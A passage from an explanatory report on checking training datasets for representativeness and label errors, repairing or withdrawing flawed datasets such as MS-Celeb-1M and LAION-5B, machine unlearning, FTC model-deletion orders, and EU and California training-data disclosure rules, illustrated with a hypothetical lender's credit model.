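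Reweighting adds no information about group C. The file still has 500 people from C, and the margin for their error rate in the test set is still 5.9 points. A wrong record among the 500 now shifts the average three times as much. Weights can't help with a group that has no records. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) describes a face dataset that combines public image collections to fill gaps in age and race, but its creators left out the "other" gender category because they lacked the data.

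### What the shares can't show

A file can match the population on every chosen group and still mislead, most obviously because some people never enter it. Alderman and colleagues note that people with impaired mobility may be less able to attend an appointment that tests whether they are eligible for a clinical trial, so the trial's data will contain too few of them. The lender similarly misses people who don't apply because they expect a refusal. They don't appear in its applications, so it has to look for them in outside sources such as a household survey.

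Weighting the second file to match all applicants also can't show whether the people the lender refused would have repaid. In the earlier application file, 10% of C's approved borrowers defaulted. With the refused applicants included, C's default rate could be from 6%, if they would all have repaid, to 46%, if none would have.

The truth is probably far from both extremes, but the lender can't narrow the range from the file without assuming something about the refused applicants. It could approve a small random sample of people it would normally refuse and see whether they repay, although some of those loans would go bad. It could also find out whether the people it refused borrowed elsewhere and repaid, though those who found another lender may be better risks than those who didn't.

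Checking proportions also can't detect wrong measurements. Alderman and colleagues point out that pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger to estimate blood oxygen, give readings that are too high for people with darker skin. Even if a hospital collected readings from a proportionate set of patients, those for darker-skinned patients would still be wrong.

Developers may also train a model to predict a proxy, something easier to measure than what they care about. One widely used US health algorithm used patients' predicted costs to measure how ill they were. Less money had historically been spent on Black patients' care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* (Ong, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that correcting this underestimate would raise the share of Black patients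 among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Adding more Black patients to the training data would not have changed what the algorithm was trained to predict.

### When group labels are missing or sensitive

All of these calculations require the lender to know who belongs to which group. Often it won't, because people may decline to answer, older records may lack the question, and merged files may use different categories. Alderman and colleagues recommend stating how many entries are "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", and why, if possible. They warn that data about underserved groups is more likely to be incomplete, so it is risky to drop records with missing entries and assume that the rest are typical.

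The lender can work out how much the blanks matter by assuming first that none of them belong to C, then that all of them do. Suppose it knew the group for 9,000 of its 10,000 records, and 450 of those belonged to C. C's share of the whole file would be between 4.5% and 14.5%. Even the upper figure is below the 15% target, so C would be short of records whichever groups the missing people belonged to. If the lender knew the group for only 8,000 records, with 400 in C, the range would be 4% to 24%. That range includes the target, so the lender could not tell whether C was short of records.

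When Tomar hid some or all of the group labels from the methods meant to make a model fairer, the audit's recommended method changed in 37% of comparisons. That was less often than when Tomar reran the audit with complete labels, which changed the recommendation in 54%. But Tomar kept every label for the evaluation itself, so the experiments don't show whether an auditor could measure group differences without labels.

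Some labels are dangerous to collect. For example, a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to their imprisonment in some countries. Alderman and colleagues advise publishing only totals when details about individuals could expose them. An organisation can also have a separate team keep the labels and give the model's developers only the counts and error rates for each group. Even then, a count of one or two may identify a person, so very small groups need care.

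The check is still necessary when the group column is removed from the training data. Alderman and colleagues note that algorithms can infer race from other information even when nobody has trained them to. A lender that deletes the column may have a model that still treats groups differently, and no way to find out.

If the lender can't ask people which group they belong to, it might estimate this from names or addresses. Small error rates then have large effects on the figures for small groups. Suppose the lender correctly identifies 90% of the people in C and wrongly assigns 5% of everyone else to C. It would assign 450 of the 500 people in C correctly, but would also put 475 people from A or B in C. C would appear to make up 9.3% of the file instead of 5%, and over half of the people assigned to it would belong to another group.

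The same mistakes would make a fairness gap look smaller. If the model were wrong about 20% of people in C and 8% of everyone else, its error rate for people estimated to be in C would be about 14%, so the gap would look about half as large as it is. To correct for this, the lender would need to measure how often the estimate was wrong, using a sample of people who had stated their own group.

### Text, images and speech

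A dataset of web pages or photographs usually doesn't record people's age or ethnicity, so the checker has to infer who appears in it. *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023) organises the work around three questions: who is in the data, what else is in it, and how the people and the other content are associated.

Some clues to who is represented are visible in the data, such as pronouns or the names of social groups in a text. Others, such as the apparent age of a person in a photograph, usually come from another model, which may itself be biased. Díaz and colleagues therefore ask checkers to record whether each result comes from the data or from a model's guess. They add that few checks work on images directly, and that existing tools work best on English and Western data.

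Checking whether a dataset is representative involves looking at how groups are portrayed as well as how often they appear, because a group can appear often but always in the same role. When Díaz and colleagues examined C4, a large collection of web text, they found about 110,000 uses of terms for old age. The words most associated with these terms included "dementia" and "degeneration", and common topics were medical conditions, assisted living and skin care. Simply adding more pages that mention older people could reinforce these associations.

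Speech datasets sometimes have labels, but it matters who chose them. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026) examines whether the speakers in each dataset described their own gender or picked from a fixed list, and whether the researchers recruited them through crowdsourcing or by working with particular communities. If the only options were "male" and "female", the dataset may include non-binary speakers whom no later check could identify.

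### Repeating the check

A dataset can become unrepresentative without changing. If the lender opens in a new region and C's share of applicants rises from 15% to 25%, C's ratio falls from 0.33 to 0.20. The lender should repeat the comparison at set intervals and after any change that could bring in different applicants, such as a new product or advertising campaign.

Old data can also do harm when people assume the patterns in it are permanent. Chasalow and Levy describe how US life insurers in the 1880s charged Black customers the standard premium but paid only two-thirds of the standard benefit. The insurers cited higher death rates among Black people in the 1870 census and other data, and argued that this difference would always exist. Campaigners replied that the end of slavery had made the old figures unreliable for predicting the future. They also argued that equal treatment was a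 right, whatever the figures showed. Repeating a representativeness check can help show whether old figures still apply, but not whether people have a right to equal treatment.

To show its work, the lender should keep each dated comparison with the source of its benchmark, the group definitions, and the number of records and test cases in each group, including the unknowns. It should also record what it decided. A note that it restricted the model to groups A and B until it had more data on C would be much better evidence than a statement that the data "was found to be representative".

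### How often datasets state who is in them

Most counts of demographic reporting come from medicine. *Transparency and Representation in Clinical Research Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* examined 118 cancer studies, and *Gender and racial bias unveiled* examined 390 studies from across clinical AI. Ong and colleagues reviewed 268 studies of eye disease from leading journals. *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer’s disease datasets* looked at 24 datasets directly. The table sets their results beside those of Almarie and colleagues for medical devices:

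| What the reviewers examined | Gave sex or gender | Gave race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| 168 AI medical devices authorised in the US in 2024 | 43.5% | 15.5% |
| 268 eye disease studies, 2020 to 2023 | 59% | 36% |
| 390 clinical AI studies | 69% | 16% |
| 118 cancer studies | 58% | 5% |
| 24 public Alzheimer's datasets | 63% | 50% |

Race or ethnicity is reported less often than sex in every row, perhaps partly because many countries don't routinely record it. In *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, 56% of the US studies gave patients' ethnicity, compared with 16% worldwide. But between a third and just over half of the sources in each row left out sex, which is much easier to record.

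Demographic reporting for medical devices has improved from a very low level. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that demographic characteristics were reported for only 4.5% of 691 devices cleared up to 2023. It breaks that figure down by the share of participants from racial or ethnic minorities, so the fair comparison is with the 15.5% of devices in 2024 that reported race or ethnicity. Comparing it with the 46% that reported either sex or race would make the improvement look much larger.

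Eye disease research shows no consistent trend in reporting race, ethnicity or ancestry. Ong and colleagues found that 46% of studies reported this information in the second half of 2020, 24% in 2021, 44% in 2022 and 35% in early 2023. Among studies funded by the US National Institutes of Health, the share reporting race reached 72% in 2021 and fell to 18% in 2022. Only 17% of the funded studies that reported race explained how they had determined it.

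The medical figures don't show whether the Stanford and Accenture survey's 46.4% for representativeness checks is accurate, because device makers may give regulators more information than appears in the public summaries. But doctors choosing a device have only the summary, and most summaries contain too little information for them to compare the test patients with their own.

Standard documentation formats omit some recommended information, and few completed examples cover health datasets. In *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched for completed examples of five formats, including datasheets and Data Cards. They found 260, of which only 18 described health datasets. They also divided the STANDING Together recommendations for documentation into 51 pieces of information and found that none of the five formats included 13 of them, such as details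 of any attempts to reduce bias.

Even when datasets state who is in them, the gaps in representation can be large. Erdman and colleagues reviewed 180 public collections of medical images and could estimate the share of children in 117. Children made up 4,558 of the 489,743 patients, or 0.9%, compared with about 4% of imaging examinations in seven US healthcare systems. Counts of patients and examinations aren't strictly comparable, but these suggest that children's share of the datasets is about a quarter of their share of imaging, a worse ratio than group C's.

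Sixteen of the 180 collections reused images from other public datasets, and eight of those left out patients' ages that their sources had included. Anyone who merges datasets can avoid this by keeping the demographic columns, or at least publishing the totals for each group.

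## How to repair, restrict or withdraw a flawed dataset

An organisation that repairs or withdraws a flawed dataset still has to deal with the models trained on it. If it published the dataset, the hardest part is reaching everyone who holds a copy. The creators of two large image datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, took them down in 2019. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) reports more than 100 uses of the two datasets, or of material made from them, in a sample of research papers from 2020.

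### What to settle in advance

An organisation should write its remediation plan before it finds a fault, because a team that has just found one usually also has a product to protect. The plan should state what triggers it, who decides, how to judge severity, how fast to act, whom to tell and how to test the repair.

For the hypothetical lender, triggers could include a failed representativeness check, a sample with too many wrong labels, a withdrawn consent, or a warning from the broker. Complaints from outsiders should count too, so the lender needs to publish an address for complaints and have someone read them.

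The severity of a fault depends on how badly it could hurt someone, how many people it affects, whether a model is currently using the data to make decisions, and whether anyone can undo the harm. The share of faulty records is a poor guide to severity. In 2023 a researcher found 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5.8 billion image links. LAION, the non-profit that made the dataset, took all of it down, although by its own figures the links made up only 0.000017% of the total (LAION, 2024).

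The lender's plan might look like this:

| Severity | Example | First step and deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The broker had no right to sell its file | Block the file and suspend the models that use it, within a day | The risk officer on duty |
| Serious | Many of group C's repayment labels are wrong | Have staff review every refusal of a group C applicant, within a week | The head of credit risk |
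| Minor | One month's records lack the applicant's region | Add the fault to the dataset's record, by the next quarterly update | The dataset's owner |

One person should be able to pause a dataset without anyone else's approval, since a mistaken pause is easy to reverse. The decision to withdraw it permanently can take longer and be made by someone whose bonus does not depend on the product.

The lender can search its lineage record to find the affected models and the teams to notify, as the section on tracing describes. People the model has already turned down are easier to overlook. If wrong labels led the model to refuse reliable payers in group C, replacing the model won't reverse those refusals, so the plan should have staff reopen the applications.

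Before the repair starts, the plan should also specify how the result will be tested. Someone outside the repair team repeats the check that found the fault, using records the team did not choose, and then compares error rates for every group in case the repair made another group's results worse.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | The records are sound and a better source for the labels exists, such as a payment ledger | Slow, and some cases have no single right label |
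| Collecting more data | A group has too few records | New loans take months or years to show an outcome, and the new data may repeat the old fault |
| Reweighting | The groups' shares are wrong but each group has enough good records | Adds no information and magnifies errors in small groups |
| Removing records | The organisation has no right to the records or can't correct them | Can make a small group smaller still |
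| Restricting use | The data is sound for some purposes only | Depends on users knowing and obeying the limits |
| Deprecation | The fault runs through the dataset, or nobody can maintain it | Leaves existing copies where they are |

An organisation will often need several of these, and the order matters. In the lender's file of approved loans, reweighting counts each group C record three times. Suppose 12% of C's repayment labels are wrong, and 3% of everyone else's. Reweighting the file before relabelling it would raise the share of wrong labels from 3.45% to 4.35%.

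Restrictions work best inside one organisation, which can block access to a file, and are much weaker for published data. Labeled Faces in the Wild is a face dataset from 2007. In 2019 its creators added a disclaimer that nobody should use it to judge whether an algorithm is fit for commercial purposes. Peng and colleagues note that the disclaimer has no legal force, and found four commercial systems advertised using their scores on the dataset. MS-Celeb-1M's licence restricted it to non-commercial research, but only 3 of the 21 code repositories offering models trained on it passed on that restriction.

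### How wrong labels create a false fairness gap

The lender's file has 500 records from group C and 9,500 from groups A and B. Suppose also that its model, which predicts only "will repay" or "will default", is truly wrong about 10% of people in every group:

| | Group C | Groups A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 500 | 9,500 |
| Wrong labels | 60 (12%) | 285 (3%) |
| True error rate of the model | 10% | 10% |
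| Error rate the lender measures | 19.6% | 12.4% |

The lender counts a prediction as wrong when it disagrees with the label. In group C, the model is wrong and the label right in 8.8% of cases (10% × 88%), and the model is right and the label wrong in 10.8% (90% × 12%), for a total of 19.6%. When both are wrong, they agree because there are only two possible answers, so the lender counts the prediction as correct. The same calculation gives 12.4% for groups A and B. The model appears to have a fairness gap of 7.2 percentage points, all of which comes from the labels.

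Reviewing only group C's labels takes 5% of the work of reviewing the whole file and finds 60 of the 345 errors, or 17%. This is a good first step, but the other labels need review too. If the lender corrected only C's labels, it would measure 10% for C and 12.4% for everyone else, and the model would now seem to favour C.

The lender can avoid this without reviewing all 9,500 other records. A random sample of 1,000 would estimate their label error rate to within about one point, and the lender could then adjust the measured rate:

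true error rate = (measured rate − label error rate) ÷ (1 − 2 × label error rate)

For A and B this is (12.4% − 3%) ÷ 0.94, or 10%.

The formula assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the label mistakes, but they may not be, because the model learned from labels with the same faults. If every wrong prediction in group C fell on a wrong label, the lender would measure an error rate of only 2%. The lender should therefore check its test labels against a source the model never learned from, such as bank statements.

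### Label errors in public test sets

The public test sets that researchers use to compare models also contain wrong labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. They trained models on each dataset and flagged the examples where a model's prediction conflicted most strongly with the given label. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where only a random sample of the flagged examples was reviewed. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

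On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.1% in QuickDraw (sketches). In the validation set of ImageNet, a widely used image collection, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or 5.8%. These figures are minimums because nobody reviewed the labels that the software did not flag.

Relabelling could not fix every error. Most workers agreed on the software's suggested replacement label for only 1,428 of the ImageNet errors. The other images showed two things at once, showed neither of the suggested ones, or left the workers divided. Northcutt and colleagues dropped these images when they calculated corrected scores.

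Correcting the labels did not change how models ranked on the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 benchmarks. But larger models reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones did, and scored worse on the mislabelled images once the labels were corrected. The researchers estimated that if mislabelled examples became 6% more prevalent in ImageNet, the small model ResNet-18 would score higher than the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. A company with messier data than ImageNet's could therefore pick the wrong model if it relied on test scores from uncorrected labels.

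The lender could use the same software to find suspect labels. On average across the ten datasets, 51% of flagged labels were real errors. At that rate, reviewing 500 flagged records would find about 255 errors, four times as many as reviewing group C's 500 records. However, the method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true answer, and at the lender it also depends on the applicant's group. If loan officers routinely declared group C's borrowers in default too early, a model could learn to predict those wrong labels and flag none of them. The lender should use the software for groups A and B and check all of group C by hand.

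Northcutt and colleagues published their corrections, but researchers may keep using the old version of a dataset after a better one is released. Other researchers found that up to 10% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had duplicates in the training data, so a model could score well by memorising them. They released a version with new images in place of the duplicates, but *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers went on using the original. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends that sites hosting datasets assign a new version number whenever a file changes, which would at least show which version produced a score.

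### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of face images, supposedly of celebrities. In 2019 an investigation by the artists Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace revealed that it included private individuals, whose pictures Microsoft's researchers had taken from the web without consent. The investigation also led Duke University to examine DukeMTMC, a set of surveillance videos for tracking people across several cameras. The university found that the dataset's creators had broken its ethics board's rules.

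The MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC datasets disappeared from their websites in spring 2019, with no explanation posted there. Microsoft, which created MS-Celeb-1M, told the *Financial Times* that "the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised in the student newspaper. Neither team publicly asked people to stop using the data, and within two months someone had uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to a file-sharing site.

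Peng and colleagues examined a 20% sample of papers that cited the datasets or their derivatives. Among those published in 2020, they counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, including uses of derivatives. If the rest resembled the sample, the totals would be about 270 and 365. The list of derivatives was incomplete. Many researchers may not have known about the withdrawal, because they had downloaded a cleaned or cropped version under another name. Five derived datasets still contained original images from MS-Celeb-1M, and two contained images from DukeMTMC.

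Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have fallen later. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using the dataset in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier count. But a search on GitHub itself found none, so the investigators relied on Google and may have missed some projects.

*Large image datasets* (2020), by Prabhu and Birhane, showed that Tiny Images contained slurs and offensive images. The dataset's creators took it offline that year, explained why in a public letter, and asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. They had considered removing only the offensive images, but the pictures were too small for anyone to identify them all reliably. ImageNet's creators faced a similar problem and instead deleted over 600,000 images from person categories they judged potentially offensive. Old copies of both datasets continued to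 circulate, and CIFAR-10, which derives from Tiny Images, remained in normal use.

### The cleaned version of LAION-5B

LAION-5B supplied training data for Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford researcher David Thiel reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in it, and outside experts had validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December and urged users to delete or clean their copies. It complained that it had learned of the report from a journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months.

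On 30 August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. Child protection organisations had supplied hashes of images and web addresses they knew to be illegal. LAION had calculated hashes for its own dataset in early 2023 for a different purpose, so it could compare the two lists without opening any images. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 in the Stanford report, though many of the 2,236 were probably dead by then.

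LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on links to suspected abuse images, but this covers only material those organisations knew about by July 2024, since a hash can't identify an image that nobody has reported. LAION also removed about 65 million other entries that its filters rated as very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords.

That larger removal also helped people who held old copies. They can compare their copy with the new version and delete everything missing from the new one. This comparison doesn't reveal which links are illegal, because they are hidden among millions of harmless ones. If LAION had published a list of the 2,236 links, anyone looking for abuse images could have used it to find them.

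Cleaning the LAION dataset did not fix the image generators already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that a researcher asked the company Runway in August 2024 why a problematic generator was still public. Runway took it down days later, eight months after LAION had withdrawn the data.

### A stroke dataset removed for copyright

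In 2026 the data platform Kaggle removed a dataset of face photographs that researchers had used to train models to detect strokes. Months earlier, the medical statistician Adrian Barnett had complained that it was "scientific nonsense". The dataset included photographs of celebrities on the red carpet and of people with Bell's palsy, a different condition, and had no confirmed diagnoses. Kaggle acted only after Barnett matched four of the pictures to a dental journal and persuaded the journal to complain about copyright, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026).

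The page now shows an error message with no explanation. Kaggle said it informs the person who uploaded a dataset, but did not answer a question about how it informs users. *Scientific Reports* has retracted three papers that relied on this or similar datasets, but researchers have continued to publish papers using them. A July 2026 preprint defended its use of another suspect stroke dataset by noting that more than 100 articles had used it. The preprint took that figure from work by Barnett, who had cited it as a warning.

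Kaggle evidently had a working procedure for copyright complaints but a much weaker one for incorrect data. The lender's plan could have the same flaw if only legal problems triggered it.

### Announcing a withdrawal

Luccioni and colleagues studied six withdrawn or partly withdrawn datasets, including those from Microsoft and Duke, and designed a standard way to do it. The creators publish a report with six parts:

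- The reasons for the withdrawal, including who could be harmed.
- How the creators will end access, notify users and deal with derived datasets.
- How someone can appeal.
- A timetable, shorter where the harm is continuing.
- Who may still see the data afterwards, for instance as legal evidence or for research into its faults.
- A check by conferences, which would require authors to confirm that they used no deprecated data.

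The report would be attached to a permanent identifier for the dataset and listed in a central repository. A researcher who found the dataset's name in an old paper could then look up its status even after the original website had gone.

In an invented example, a laboratory withdraws a dataset of six million face images. It emails everyone who applied to download them, finds another site hosting a copy, and asks that site to remove it within 30 days and post a notice in its place. The laboratory can email the applicants only because it kept their addresses, which it would not have if people could download the dataset anonymously.

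The conference check would probably do the most to stop researchers from using a withdrawn dataset, because they need to publish, but it would not affect a company that trains a model privately. Dataset creators may also be reluctant to state their full reasons for withdrawing a dataset, because an explanation could be used as an admission in court. Luccioni and colleagues accept vaguer wording in such cases, though it makes it harder for owners of derived datasets to tell whether their data has the same fault.

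Some datasets have no active creators left. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that government agencies, industry groups and public-interest groups could then issue the report and keep lists of deprecated benchmarks. Such a body might have its own motives for discrediting a benchmark, so under the proposal it should explain its reasons more openly than the creators would have to.

### Repairing the models

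Training uses examples to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The model doesn't use the file after training, so correcting group C's labels changes no decisions until someone replaces the model.

Retraining from scratch on the corrected data is the most dependable remedy. This is cheap for a credit model with 10,000 records, but for a large language model it can cost as much as the original training. Developers therefore look for shortcuts, such as training the existing model a little further on good data. Luccioni and colleagues warn that researchers often overestimate how much this further training changes a model and underestimate the influence of individual examples.

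Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing the influence of particular examples without retraining the whole model. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if it had never been trained on them. One approach is to plan for deletion before training. For example, a lender could split its records at random into ten parts, train a separate small model on each, and combine their predictions by vote. To remove one applicant, it would retrain only the model trained on that applicant's record.

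The reduction in retraining disappears quickly as deletion requests accumulate. If 30 randomly chosen applicants ask for deletion at once, each part has a 96% chance of containing at least one of their records, so the lender would have to retrain nearly everything. Each small model would also learn from only about 50 of group C's records, which could worsen its predictions for C.

Other methods adjust a finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material. They are the usual choice for large language models but are harder to trust. Researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly removed material by rewording a question, training the model slightly further or compressing it. A fair test therefore has to include such recovery attempts and, ideally, a comparison with a model trained without the data. A developer able to train that comparison model at full size could use it in place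 of the adjusted one.

Even retraining may not protect the people in the deleted records. Luccioni and colleagues cite work in which researchers recovered details of an original dataset after its owners had retrained the model on a redacted version. Someone who kept the old model can compare its output with the new one's for clues to what the owners removed.

Unlearning also suits some faults better than others. It makes sense when the lender must remove the influence of the broker's applicants from its model. When group C's labels are wrong, the lender should retrain instead, because it still wants the model to learn from those people, with the right labels.

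### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC first did so in 2019, in a case against Cambridge Analytica over data from Facebook users.

In a 2021 case, the FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had switched on face recognition for most users without asking and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete those photos, and 90 days to delete numerical descriptions of the faces of users who had not consented and any models developed "in whole or in part" from users' biometric information. The company had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury and keep records proving that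 it had complied.

The order is broad because the words "in part" cover any model to which the users' photos made even a small contribution. But Everalbum itself had to identify those models. A company with poor lineage records could swear in good faith that it had deleted everything and be wrong. The FTC can demand records and interview staff, but the deletion terms do not require an independent search for surviving copies.

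The FTC took the same approach in later orders. It required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from children's data and pay $1.5 million. It required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its face recognition system and the algorithms built on them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

The FTC may now be moving away from requiring deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which it had accused of violating its own privacy policy by giving nearly three million users' photos to another company. The settlement barred OkCupid from misrepresenting its practices but did not require anyone to delete data or models. On the day it was announced, commissioner Mark Meador called deletion one of "the more extreme measures", but kept all options open (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion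 remedies*).

Meador argues that a remedy has to solve the actual problem. Deleting a model can be disproportionate if most of its data was lawful. But without deletion, a company can keep and sell a model it could not have built honestly, even if it is banned from making future misstatements.

Clarifai, the AI company that received the photos, nevertheless told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It also certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, about 12 years after OkCupid provided them in 2014. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

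### How many organisations have a working plan

In the Stanford and Accenture survey, 43.7% of the firms asked said they required remediation plans. There seems to be no outside count to compare this with. Companies rarely announce that they have corrected an internal dataset, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a firm has a good plan or any plan at all.

The public cases suggest that good practice was rare, at least in the past. Of the six datasets that Luccioni and colleagues studied, three vanished without an explanation on their websites, and only the creators of Tiny Images asked people to stop using theirs. These datasets were controversial and most came from research groups, so they are weak evidence of how a bank treats its loan file. Rondina and colleagues found that none of 100 popular datasets had a list of corrections on its download page. Their sample covers more ordinary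 data, but it also includes only published datasets.

Outsiders also find faults mainly in datasets they can examine. Prabhu and Birhane credited ImageNet's curators with allowing such examination, unlike the curators of secretive datasets. Barnett's team now plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets, which should give a better idea of how many need repair, but not of how many owners are ready to repair them.

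### Records of a plan in use

LAION published a dated log of its repair, with the number of hashes each partner supplied and the number of matches. The lender could keep a similar log for group C's labels:

| Date | Entry | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May | An analyst finds 6 wrong labels in a random sample of 50 | The record numbers and matching bank statements |
| 5 May | The head of credit risk rates the fault serious and sends C's refusals to staff | The signed decision |
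| 8 May | A lineage search finds two models and a copy in the marketing department | The search results and each team's reply |
| 29 May | Staff finish checking the file and correct 345 labels | The old and new value of every label |
| 12 June | A retrained model passes its test and replaces the old one | Error rates by group, and a hash of the model in service |
| 30 June | Staff finish reopening refused applications | Each new decision and the letter to the applicant |

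An auditor should be able to follow one fault from the first entry to the last. The auditor can then check whether the old values of a few corrected records remain in the marketing department's copy or in the training data of the models now in service. If they do, the lender closed the case too early.

An empty log also needs an explanation. Northcutt and colleagues found errors in all ten test sets they examined, so a lender that has recorded no faults in a year has probably not been looking for them. The auditor can check by comparing 100 randomly chosen labels with the bank statements.

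## What laws require and what AI developers disclose

Some laws on training data require companies to keep records that regulators can demand, and others require them to publish a summary. In the European Union (EU), the record-keeping duties that would cover the hypothetical lender's credit model do not apply until December 2027, but developers of general-purpose models already have to publish training-data summaries. California has a similar law for generative AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all published EU summaries. Across four of these summaries, one from each company, the only crawled website named is X, which xAI owns.

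### Which duties apply in December 2026

| Duty | Who can see the result | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10: manage and check the data behind high-risk systems | Regulators | Applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring |
| EU AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV: write technical documentation for those systems | Regulators | Same date |
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(a): write technical documentation for general-purpose models | Regulators, on request | In force |
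| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d): publish a summary of training content | Everyone | In force for models released since 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| California's AB 2013: publish a summary of training datasets | Everyone | In force since 1 January 2026, while xAI challenges it in court |

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley (2026). It postponed the duties for uses listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). These uses include credit scoring (Shumaker, *EU AI Act*, 2026). Other high-risk systems have until 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has mostly gained time.

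The Omnibus did not postpone the summary requirement for general-purpose models. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What the EU will require for high-risk systems

Article 10 covers all four practices to some degree. A developer must manage its design choices, its assumptions, and the way it labels and cleans data. It must know where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. It must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take measures against them, and it must identify gaps in the data and ways to fill them.

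The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The developer must judge this against the system's purpose, the people on whom it will be used and the place where they live. Because the Act sets no ratio, the lender would have to argue that a file with a third of the expected group C records is good enough for its model, or fix the file. To check, the lender may need sensitive data such as ethnicity. The Omnibus extends the legal basis for using such data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

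Article 10 is weaker on traceability. It covers the origin of a system's data but doesn't expressly require a company to trace a source forward to every model that used it. The lender could comply with the wording and still struggle to find all the models affected by a bad file.

Under Article 11, the developer must write technical documentation before it releases the system and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including "datasheets" that describe the training datasets' provenance, scope and main characteristics, and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data. The developer must also include signed and dated test reports. Unlike the datasheets that Gebru and colleagues proposed, the documentation goes to regulators, so an applicant whom the lender refused would have no right to read it.

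### What the EU requires for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models must document their data in more detail for regulators than for the public. The confidential documentation under Article 53(1)(a) must include the number of data points, how the developer selected them, and its methods for detecting unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. Developers must also give some information to companies that build on their models, including the type and provenance of the training data. Models released under a free and open-source licence are mostly exempt from these two duties, but not from the public summary.

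Article 53 also requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets companies mine text and data unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it is unsettled which methods besides robots.txt count as such an opt-out. Whether the policy must cover training outside the EU is also unsettled, although the Act's introductory text indicates that it must.

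In July 2025, the European Commission published a six-page form for the public summary, the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Its three sections cover general information, data sources, and processing. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, developers have to post the completed form on their website and wherever they distribute the model by the time it launches in the EU.

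Parts of the form allow vague answers. Developers report the amount of data in one of three bands, and the top band for text is more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that such bands often group very different models together. The non-profit Open Future had proposed that developers report precise sizes, and it complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office weakened much of the detail.

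Developers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data for its type of content, such as text or images (datos.gob.es, 2025). At most 33 datasets can pass that threshold for any one type. A developer that trained on 40 public text datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them, because each would make up 2.5%.

For crawled data, the form has a field for the top 10% of domain names, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. This field is the most useful one for a website owner, but in their summaries the four large developers fill it in with categories instead of domain names.

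### What California requires

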